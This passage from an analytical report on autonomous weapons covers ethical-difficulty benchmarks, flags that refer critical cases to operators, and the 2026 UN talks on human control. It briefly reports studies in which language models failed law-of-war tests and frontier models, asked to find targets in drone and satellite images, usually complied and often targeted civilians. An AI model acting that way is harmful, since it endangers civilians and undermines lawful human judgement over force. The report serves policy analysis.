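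Under the call's targets, by the end of the second phase a benchmark should be able to assess 95% of the scenarios it was meant for and return the correct level 95% of the time. But the worked example for the second target counts how often 50 similar scenarios get the same score, so a benchmark that was wrong in the same way every time would do very well.

DARPA awarded seven contracts in December 2024, to Lockheed Martin, RTX, the University of New South Wales and others (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

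*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs a simulated drone through many versions of a mission and gives each version a difficulty score from 0 to 100. Its worked example, for detecting vehicles, scores rain, fog, altitude and hours from noon. The lowest of these four scores becomes the score for "ethical difficulty", on the reasoning that a success proves no more than the easiest factor allows. A mission in thick fog but no rain would therefore count as easy. More importantly, these factors describe how hard it is to see, so even a scenario in which a soldier surrenders would be rated about as easy as possible if it took place at noon under a clear sky.

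In the benchmark's 215 configurations, with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances, the drone identified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in configurations with low difficulty scores. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. This is a good reason to set a limit before activation, but it doesn't provide a way to flag critical states in the field, because a weapon there lacks the simulator's data on where every bystander is.

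Arkin, Wagner and colleagues address legality more directly in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In their main example, a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital and an apartment building, with a lone taxi to the south. They score the difficulty of such a case before any simulation runs, and score the weapon's behaviour separately. For legality, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means minimal compliance, as defined by a military lawyer. The legal judgment therefore comes from a person who knows the whole scenario in advance.

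Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assume that the problem of measuring ethical attributes has been solved, and they leave any principle that resists measurement to the commander. They give more weight to measures that vary across scenarios, because those help to tell options apart. This method can go wrong when casualties are high in every scenario, because casualties then get less weight.

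Much of this work treats moral questions as questions about probability. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, told The New Republic that "the idea of doubt for us is really more like probability". But a soldier may have no doubt about what a target is and still hesitate to shoot.

The evidence so far is discouraging for designs that rely on a language model to recognize the cases that need judgment. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 language models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and found systematic failures. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), leading models asked to find targets in drone and satellite images usually complied and often targeted civilians.

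### A surrender and a shelter

Suppose an enemy soldier drops a rifle and raises both hands. The weapon's software correctly classifies the figure as a soldier, with 99% confidence. The principle of distinction protects combatants who have surrendered, as Arkin and colleagues note, so shooting would be unlawful.

In another case, the weapon correctly identifies an enemy missile launcher, which is a lawful target. The building next to it is marked on the map as an empty warehouse, but forty civilians are sheltering in the basement, and nobody has recorded this.

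| Criterion | Surrendering soldier | Launcher beside the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| The system is uncertain | No: it is sure, and correct | No: it is sure, and correct |
| The stakes are high | Not recognized, unless its values distinguish surrender | Not recognized, because the map shows an empty building |
| The situation is unfamiliar | Perhaps, if surrender was rare in training | No: it looks like any other warehouse |
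| The law or morality calls for judgment | Yes, but the software must recognize surrender | Yes, but nothing in its data shows why |

Better calibration would not help the soldier, because the software classifies whether someone is a soldier, not whether the law allows anyone to attack that person now. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might react to the raised hands, but a model that learned to tell soldiers from civilians by uniforms and weapons probably learned little about hands. The designers could add a "surrendering" label, which would turn part of the problem into ordinary doubt that they can measure. This would work for the forms of surrender they thought of and had examples of, such as raised hands or a white flag, but a soldier too badly hurt to raise a hand might still be labeled "soldier".

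The shelter is a harder case because neither the image nor the map shows that people are inside. Referring the decision to an operator would not be enough if the operator saw only the same image and map. The operator would need another source, such as a local official or camera footage of people going in, and time to consult it. A crude rule that refers every strike near any building would give the operator a chance to check, but it would also refer many strikes near empty warehouses.

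Both cases would be missed flags, meaning critical states that the system handles by itself. They would be hard to notice in the system's records, which would show a correctly identified soldier and a correctly identified launcher.

### What a good flag does to the port

Suppose the port's flag is much better than we would expect from these cases. Of the day's 10,000 tracks, 100 are critical. The flag catches 95% of the critical tracks and wrongly marks 5% of the others as critical.

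The system catches 95 of the 100 critical tracks and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 tracks, which is 495. The operator therefore gets 590 referrals a day, about one every two and a half minutes, and only 16% of them are critical. Most referrals are false alarms because ordinary tracks outnumber critical ones by 99 to 1.

The designers can make the flag more sensitive, at the cost of more false alarms.

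| | Catches 95%, with 5% false alarms | Catches 99%, with 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tracks referred | 95 | 99 |
| Other tracks referred | 495 | 1,485 |
| Total referrals a day | 590 | 1,584 |
| Share of referrals that are critical | 16% | 6% |
| Missed flags a day | 5 | 1 |

The second setting catches four more critical tracks a day and adds 994 referrals, or about 250 for each extra catch. This leaves the operator an average of 55 seconds per referral, and so many false alarms may make the operator less careful. Hiring more operators would give each referral more time, but most of that time would go to tracks that did not need a person.

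Even the first setting is optimistic, because the image detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed over 60% of unfamiliar inputs at the same 5% false alarm rate. A flag that missed 60 of the port's 100 critical tracks would still produce 535 referrals a day, so the operator would be almost as busy and could easily believe that the flag was working. An opponent may also try to look routine, which would raise the miss rate further.

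Using all four criteria together would catch more critical states, though all four could still miss the shelter. It would also raise more false alarms. If each criterion independently flagged 5% of ordinary tracks by mistake, together they would flag about 18.5%, or more than 1,800 a day.

### How many tests it takes

A military that wants to rely on a flag needs to know how often it misses critical states. Measuring this takes a lot of testing because critical states are rare and the tolerable miss rate is low.

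Testers need about 300 independent critical cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the flag's miss rate is below 1%. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in *n* cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. If the flag misses one case, the first requirement rises from about 300 cases to about 470.

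At the port, a 1% miss rate still means one missed flag a day, and 0.1% means one every ten days. A good flag can also fail the test by bad luck, since one with a true miss rate of 0.1% has about a one in four chance of missing at least one of 300 cases.

The port's own traffic would contain 300 critical tracks in three days. To find them, people would have to examine all 30,000 tracks independently, or a well-chosen sample over a longer period, and establish what each object was. Checking only the tracks the system flagged would leave out the critical ones it missed. The cases also have to be separate, because 300 radar readings of the same fishing boat are closer to one test than to 300. For this reason, Lawal and colleagues put all the data from each engine in either the training set or the test set.

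The simulation software that Diller and colleagues describe can produce tens of thousands of variations. But DARPA's call for proposals acknowledges that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up.

All these figures assume that the tests resemble the battlefield. Lawal and colleagues found that tuning a method on familiar data helped in familiar conditions and under mild changes, but under severe changes the gains in tuning had almost no relation to later performance (a correlation of 0.04). Three hundred successes in calm weather would therefore be weak evidence of performance in a storm, and a military that wanted the same assurance for both would need about 300 cases in each. It would also need them for each kind of critical state, because a system that flags all of 3,000 simulated surrenders with a white flag might still miss a soldier who surrenders without one.

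## Meaningful human control: what the phrase requires

Meaningful human control began as a campaigners' phrase, so testers have no measure of it comparable to counting how often a flag misses a critical state. Since 2013, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have tried to turn the phrase into conditions that a weapon and the people around it can meet or fail.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 the British government told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British non-profit that works to prevent unnecessary harm from weapons, wanted to know what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a paper on British policy that Article 36 published in 2013. Article 36's paper set three requirements. The people responsible for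 an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

That November, Article 36 asked CCW delegates in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. The paper argued that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roams at will and kills without reporting back, and that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control. States would have to decide how much more control than this is enough. Article 36 (2014) then asked states to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement, and the phrase became a major theme of the first CCW talks on autonomous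 weapons.

People have not always meant the same thing by the phrase. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three possible objects of control: weapon systems, their critical functions, and individual attacks. A port commander who can switch the system off has some control over the weapon. Control over individual attacks requires more, since someone would have to consider each raid, or perhaps each track.

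### Two lists of conditions

In a briefing for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, named four elements of human control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
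- People are accountable to a certain standard.

These elements apply before, during and after the fighting, but the strictest requirement concerns attacks. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to, and a person must make a legal judgment about each attack. That person must work at the tactical level, close to the fighting, so a general's standing order is not enough.

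Much then depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law leaves this partly open, since a single attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. If a commander could call a month's defence of the port one attack, one order would cover every shot. They want a requirement of human control partly to prevent "attack" from being interpreted this broadly.

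Horowitz and Scharre started instead from weapons that militaries already use, because they thought that states would not adopt a definition that outlawed uncontroversial ones. They criticized a stricter list from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack quickly. They replied that people have used weapons without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their own list has three parts:

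- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have proper training.

A standard based on current practice can't easily show that current practice is wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, concludes that human control over them has already become effectively meaningless in some situations. If so, some of the weapons that Horowitz and Scharre used as their baseline should have failed the test for meaningful control.

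### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their everyday actions. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential answer, the process behind an action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a good reason to run outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to act on it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applied this idea to people and machines working together, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

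The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can test this by changing a fact that matters and asking whether the system's behaviour would change too. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow fails this test. It classified its pictures well, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognizes soldiers but shoots those who are surrendering does not track a reason that matters.

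The degree of responsiveness required depends on the context. An autonomous weapon might attack the launcher beside the hidden shelter, but so might a pilot with the same map. Requiring perfect responsiveness would therefore rule out much of human warfare too.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

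Neither condition requires an operator to be present when the weapon fires. Meeting both does not make an attack right. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the weapon is under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is clearly to blame.

### What engineers can check

Tracking and tracing are hard to use as design specifications. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four more practical properties and illustrates them with automated cars and hiring software. The right-hand column applies them to the port.

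| Property | What engineers could check at the port |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain, with moral as well as technical limits, and stays inside it | Whether the software enforces the zone and the list of objects it must never engage |
| People and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Whether the operator knows which kinds of track the flag tends to miss |
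| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | Whether the operator has the time, information and controls to stop a bad shot |
| Each action links to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | Whether the records connect each shot to whoever set the target profile, the zone and the penalties |

Under the third property, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver may have the authority to take over an automated car but lack the ability if the warning comes at the last second. A manager who signs off on hiring software's recommendations without assessing the candidates has the same problem.

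Engineers can test a boundary or a log fairly directly, but deciding whether the boundary is in the right place is harder. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral limits will stay blurred and that checking them takes deliberation. For a weapon, commanders and lawyers would do much of that work.

### Control, judgment, oversight, approval and responsibility

Diplomats often use these words almost interchangeably. Article 36 itself has described "human judgement" and "human involvement" as names for the same or similar concepts. But a person can have one of these things and still lack control:

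- **Judgment** means weighing whether force is right in the circumstances. An analyst may judge that a target is a school and have no power to stop the strike.
- **Oversight** means watching a system with some power to intervene. It provides little control if the person cannot spot a problem and act before the weapon fires.
- **Approval** means saying yes, which someone can do without thinking about the target at all.
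- **Responsibility** means being answerable for what happened. A government can assign it to someone who could not have prevented the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that this may be unfair and hard to enforce in court, since criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

To have meaningful control of a weapon, a person must know enough to decide well, and their decision must affect what the weapon does.

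### Control spread across a military staff

These distinctions still leave open whose control matters. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners and argued that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. Most of the important decisions may have been made by the time a pilot takes off. In Ekelhof's view, intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

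The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) gives the example of an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Staff have already approved the target, estimated the risk to civilians and recommended the weapon. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis.

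Considered alone, this pilot is uncomfortably similar to the person with the button and the light. The military organization as a whole may still have considerable control, because its commanders, lawyers, planners and intelligence officers have studied the compound. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* extends the argument to developers and to the planners who authorize an autonomous weapon for a campaign. Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) goes further, arguing that such a process can make it lawful in many situations to use weapons that need no direct human input during targeting.

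The F-16 example is convincing because people examined that particular compound. If an autonomous weapon finds its own targets, all the staff can do their jobs well without anyone considering the boat it eventually hits. Roff and Moyes would not accept control at higher levels as a substitute for a legal judgment about each attack. Dividing the work can also leave some people with the understanding and others with the responsibility, as it did with the programmers and the commander.

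### Strict control as the default

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who work at Italian universities, reject a single standard for every weapon. In their view, people must be able to catch a weapon's mistakes, must remain criminally responsible for its use, and must make the decisions that affect human life. How closely they need to be involved depends on the weapon and the setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of control, from the strictest to the loosest:

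1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects targets, and a person must approve them.
4. Software selects and engages targets while a person supervises with a veto.
5. Software does all of this after activation, without further human involvement.

Under their proposal, level 1 or 2 would apply to every weapon unless states agreed on an exception. An exception would specify what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, level 4 could be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, in a sufficiently structured setting. The proposal would rule out level 5 unless the limits on area and time were tight enough for people to reliably trace each targeting decision to a human operator.

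Selective deferral reverses this order, which matters most in situations nobody foresaw. Their rule sends such a situation to a person because no exception covers it, whereas selective deferral leaves it with the machine unless it triggers the flag. Under their rule, the decision about the launcher beside the hidden shelter would therefore go to a person, who would at least have a chance to ask about the building.

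Requiring a person to choose every target would slow the defence, so during a drone raid on a port, some drones would probably get through. An exception for uncrewed drones over open water would help, but a person would still have to decide whether to attack small boats. States would have to agree on each exception, and those that already own weapons that can select targets without a person might prefer to have no rule at all.

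### Four cases

The table applies three of the conditions to three weapons and to an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen.

| Case | Did someone make an informed decision? | Does the system track the reasons that matter? | Does someone understand it and accept responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Yes, but the information goes out of date | Poorly | Possibly |
| Long-range missile fired at a chosen target | Yes | Mostly, if the flight is short | Yes, with proper training |
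| Close-in gun used against missiles | Yes, at activation | Well enough if only missiles match its profile | Yes, if the crew knows its limits |
| Operator who approves everything | No | No | Doubtful |

Suppose a navy lays mines across a harbour entrance and sets them to explode when they detect a certain sound and magnetic field. Even if the officer in charge understands the mines perfectly, they would also explode in response to a ferry with a matching signature, or a warship after a ceasefire.

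Article 36 treats limits on area and time as an important way to control weapons that find their own targets. Its example is a shell that, soon after launch, searches a small area for the heat of a vehicle's engine and could mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle. A commander can reasonably know what is in a small area for a few minutes, but nobody can know what will cross a shipping lane over several months. A mine with a short timer in a closed channel might therefore meet the requirement for meaningful human control, while a long-lived mine in open water would not.

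A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and may be unable to recall the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot has made an informed decision about a particular target and knows how the missile behaves. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree about missiles that lock onto a target a person has already selected.

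They are more wary of one mode of the British Brimstone missile, in which the operator marks out an area and the missile finds a target inside it. This mode did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. A missile's range matters less than whether a person picked its target.

At least 30 countries have automatic defences, such as close-in guns on ships, that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a person supervises. Horowitz and Scharre locate human control in the rules of engagement, the decision to activate the system and the power to switch it off. The power to switch it off may be worth little when a missile is seconds away. A better argument for human control is that a commander at sea can be confident, before activating the gun, that anything small, very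 fast and heading for the ship is a missile. If the same gun guarded a port and its target profile included slow objects, it would encounter fishing boats and light aircraft, and the commander could be less confident that whatever fitted the profile was a missile.

An operator may approve everything a system proposes, even when the weapon itself is not autonomous. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press reports about software that the Israeli military allegedly used to propose bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the target was male. The software reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases.

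Officially, a person approved each target, which is level 3 on the five-level scale. If the reports are accurate, the staff who gave these approvals had less control than the crew of a close-in gun, who do not approve individual shots. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want to extend the demand for meaningful human control to software that only gives advice, with better design, clear responsibilities and training against automation bias.

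### Is the phrase too vague?

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) objects that the phrase gained support quickly although nobody knew what it meant. Horowitz and Scharre had already warned that it could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to settle the dispute. A government could endorse the phrase without giving up any of its weapons.

Defenders of the phrase reply that its vagueness was useful. Article 36 (2016) said that it had always meant the phrase to structure debate rather than settle it, and Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" as a sign that states still have to work out the details. Governments that could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons could at least discuss what people should do. Roff and Moyes add that simply telling states to obey the law would not avoid the problem, because states can also stretch legal terms such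 as "attack".

That defence was stronger in 2014 than it is now, after more than a decade of talks. A better reply is that people have since proposed specific conditions, and their lists overlap. The conditions are generally that someone understands the weapon and its setting, can influence what it does, and will answer for the result. The main disagreements are about how much understanding is enough, who must have it, and whether someone must consider each attack. These gaps are real, but legal rules often use thresholds that need interpretation. The rule of proportionality, for example, depends on what counts as "excessive" harm.

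*Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* (Minor and Moyes, 2025) found several of the conditions in the Geneva treaty draft of November 2024, including limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and scale of operations. It also found a major omission in the draft, which did not clearly require users to understand the system and its likely effects where they use it. A state could therefore limit the port system's zone and hours in line with the draft and still give the system to a commander who did not know what its flag misses.

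## Human judgement and control in the United Nations talks

The draft that Minor and Moyes criticized was an early version. The Group of Governmental Experts kept revising the text and adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, in report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is not a treaty and binds no state, but Russia, the United States, China and the states that want strict new rules all accepted it, so it is a fair guide to what governments can agree on today.

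### From guiding principles to a rolling text

The Group first agreed on a view of the human role in its eleven guiding principles of 2019. One was that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under another, "human-machine interaction" could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as it kept the weapon's use lawful. A government could read this as requiring only good design and testing, with nobody watching the weapon in action. The Group went a little further in its 2023 report, where it agreed that control was needed to uphold the law and suggested limits on targets, duration and area.

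Later in 2023 the treaty's parties asked the Group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a treaty or a declaration, so governments that disagreed on which to adopt could still work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, produced a "rolling text" in 2024 and reissued it as the talks went on.

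Its central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This dropped the word "meaningful", and "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of control to vary with the weapon and the setting. Delegates argued about what the phrase meant through much of their September 2025 session, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes. Pakistan gave the clearest answer, according to the South Korean weekly 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. An operator at the port who concludes that a boat is full of families has exercised judgement,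 but has control only if able to stop the gun from firing.

The version of 18 December 2025, published as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed five measures that states should take to ensure judgement and control:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.
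- Make sure that the users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Make sure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
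- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

This list does not require a weapon to consult a person during an attack, though it does not rule out selective deferral. A commander could do most of what it lists before the attack, through prior control.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report sets out which weapons the rest of the text covers. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be able to perform all three critical functions without an operator intervening, and to kill people by doing so. Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

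The December draft had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari thinks the difference matters. A missile battery can use data from a weather station but can also fire without it, so under the older wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new wording might cover any sensor that feeds a targeting network. If so, states might have to give equipment that is not a weapon the legal review required for new weapons. The Chair told delegates that the two wordings meant the same thing.

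Before the adoption, the Chair also put several readings of the paragraph on record, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript of 4 September. The test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The Group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. If people give the weapon only a category of targets, and the system works out which objects in that category to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon. The Chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers themselves had identified. The contrast implies that a weapon sent against such a formation may fall outside the description.

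These readings help, but they are the Chair's own. Sari concludes that the paragraph leaves important questions open and that they will probably come up again in any future negotiation. The paragraph allows for this, since it does not prejudge later understandings.

### "Control and human judgment"

During the last week, the main phrase changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer modifies "control", and delegates on both sides treated the change as substantive.

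In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that coupling the two words in the older phrase invited people to read them as a demand for continuous human control while the weapon operates. Its delegate said that people can also exercise judgement through design, operational limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain supported the change for a related reason. It said that people are only one of the means by which an armed force controls its weapons, and that human judgement about what the law requires is the indispensable part.

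Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep the older word order. 한겨레21 reports that they worried someone could read "control" without "human" as control by a machine. Human Rights Watch likewise asked states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control" in its 1 September statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the draft then explained that humans exercise the control.

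The draft's explanation also left a loophole by allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh warned that indirect control could become remote or merely procedural, but Canada welcomed the flexibility and said that control could come before or during an attack.

Another proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected with a case similar to the port's, in which an air defence system faces a threat that arrives within seconds. It argued that a person probably could not intervene meaningfully while the system was running, so the requirement would contradict the idea of autonomy. This is a strong objection to a rule for every weapon, but a weaker one to a rule for slow targets such as boats, where the operator may have minutes.

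The ICRC took a position between these two. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Under this approach, using a weapon without an operator at the controls is not automatically unlawful, but a commander who cannot say what the weapon will do when and where it is used would struggle to meet this requirement.

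### What the Group deleted

The Group worked from a draft report dated 7 July and a revision dated 3 September, both listed by UNODA. Paragraph numbers changed as clauses were added and removed, so the measures on human control are in paragraph 36 in July, 37 or 38 in some of the week's papers, and 36 again at the end. The table tracks some of the clauses. Its last column relies on 한겨레21, which compared the report published on 14 September with the June draft.

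| Clause | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Ban on use where the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | No |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Yes | Yes | No |
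| No making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not in these words | Yes | No |

The first deletion in the table is the most serious for a weapon that finds its own targets. 한겨레21 reports that the United States considered the ban redundant because another clause already confined these weapons to lawful use. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. Austria replied that the deleted clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

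Both sides may be right about the law and still disagree about the value of writing it down. If the American argument is correct, using a weapon with unforeseeable effects is as unlawful as before. But anyone challenging such a use now has to derive the rule from general principles and defend it against governments that have just argued for removing the explicit wording.

The dispute over explainability was more technical. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" had no clear meaning. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then defined them. Traceability, for example, meant recording, preserving and being able to reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey objected that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that this was not being asked for. According to the United Nations transcript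 for 3 September, the Chair still had these terms in the draft that day, with added clarification, but they do not appear in the published report.

Some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because it sounded like treaty language. The Chair thought that "should" might weaken obligations that states already have, and so removed the paragraph.

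It is less clear what happened to the clause on mission parameters. Turkey interpreted a paragraph 36(d) on that subject in a statement it read out hours before the adoption, so the clause seems to have been in the draft that day. 한겨레21 found it missing from the published report. Either the Group removed it at the very end, or some version of it remained that the magazine considered too weak to count.

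Some safeguards had been dropped before the final week. The December draft restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, but the July draft did not. In August the ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and asked for a restriction to military objectives *by nature*, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon given its target profile in the morning would not distinguish between the two.

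The report still contained substantial provisions when the Chair presented it to the preparatory meeting for the treaty's Review Conference. The Chair's summary, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, included a requirement of control and human judgment, an account of how people exercise them, and related measures. It also included testing and other steps to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for fundamental last-minute changes.

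### Who wants what

The number of governments ready to negotiate on the rolling text grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. In November 2025, 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, put their names to Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the November 2026 Review Conference. The counts measure slightly different things, since a state can want a treaty without liking this draft.

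Austria supports binding rules, arguing that governments will otherwise each interpret the law in their own way. Panama added that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a violation. The ICRC wants stricter limits than any version of the Group's text has contained. In addition to the restriction to military objectives by nature, its August paper proposes prohibiting any autonomous weapon that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender.

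Turkey joined the consensus with reservations, which it asked the Chair to record. It read the references to control and human judgment as creating no standard beyond existing IHL and as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the clause on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorized. Turkey's statement does not bind other governments, but its position on direct control is close to what the ICRC said about the law. A state that wants to require constant direct control will therefore find little support in the adopted text.

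Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL and that each state should choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. But if every state chooses its own form of control, no outsider can say that a chosen form is inadequate. The port's owner, for example, could name the flag itself as its form of control.

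The United States also holds that existing law is enough. Reuters reported in March that both countries hold this view, in a story carried by bdnews24 (2026). In Geneva, American delegates worked mainly on the wording. They questioned clauses they considered redundant and proposed that the text refer to the rules "applicable in armed conflict". US domestic policy uses another phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

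China welcomed the September report, supported further development of rules within the treaty, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In an earlier working paper, from 2022, it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described them by five features, including that no human intervenes at any point in the mission and that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. A system that refers even a few tracks to an operator, or that has an off switch, would lack at least one of these features. China could therefore support a ban without giving up a weapon like the port's.

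### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, ending in a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

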